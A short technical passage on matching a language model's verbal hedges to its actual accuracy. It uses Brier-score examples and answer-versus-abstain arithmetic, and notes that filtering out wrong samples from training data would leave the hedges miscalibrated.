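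The original hedge expressed too little confidence for an answer that is right 70% of the time. If readers take "I'm not sure, maybe" to mean 40%, the expected Brier score is 0.30. Removing the hedge, so that readers assume 90%, improves the score to 0.25. The matched hedge does best. If readers take "likely" to mean 65%, the score is 0.21.

On a harder question, where the model names the same city in only 4 of 20 samples and is right 20% of the time, removing the hedge worsens the expected score from 0.20 to 0.65. With these readers, plain wording scores better than the vague hedge only when accuracy is above 65%. A curator who first measures how often the model's samples agree could therefore delete only the needless hedges.

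The better choice between answering and abstaining also differs for the two questions. If a wrong answer loses one point and abstaining scores zero, answering the first question earns 0.4 points on average, so the model should answer it. Answering the second loses 0.6 points on average, so "I don't know" is the better response.

If a correctness filter drops the six wrong samples, the model will name Nouakchott more often, and "likely" will understate how consistently it gives that answer. The hedges will keep matching the model's behaviour only if those six samples stay in the training data, each marked as doubtful.
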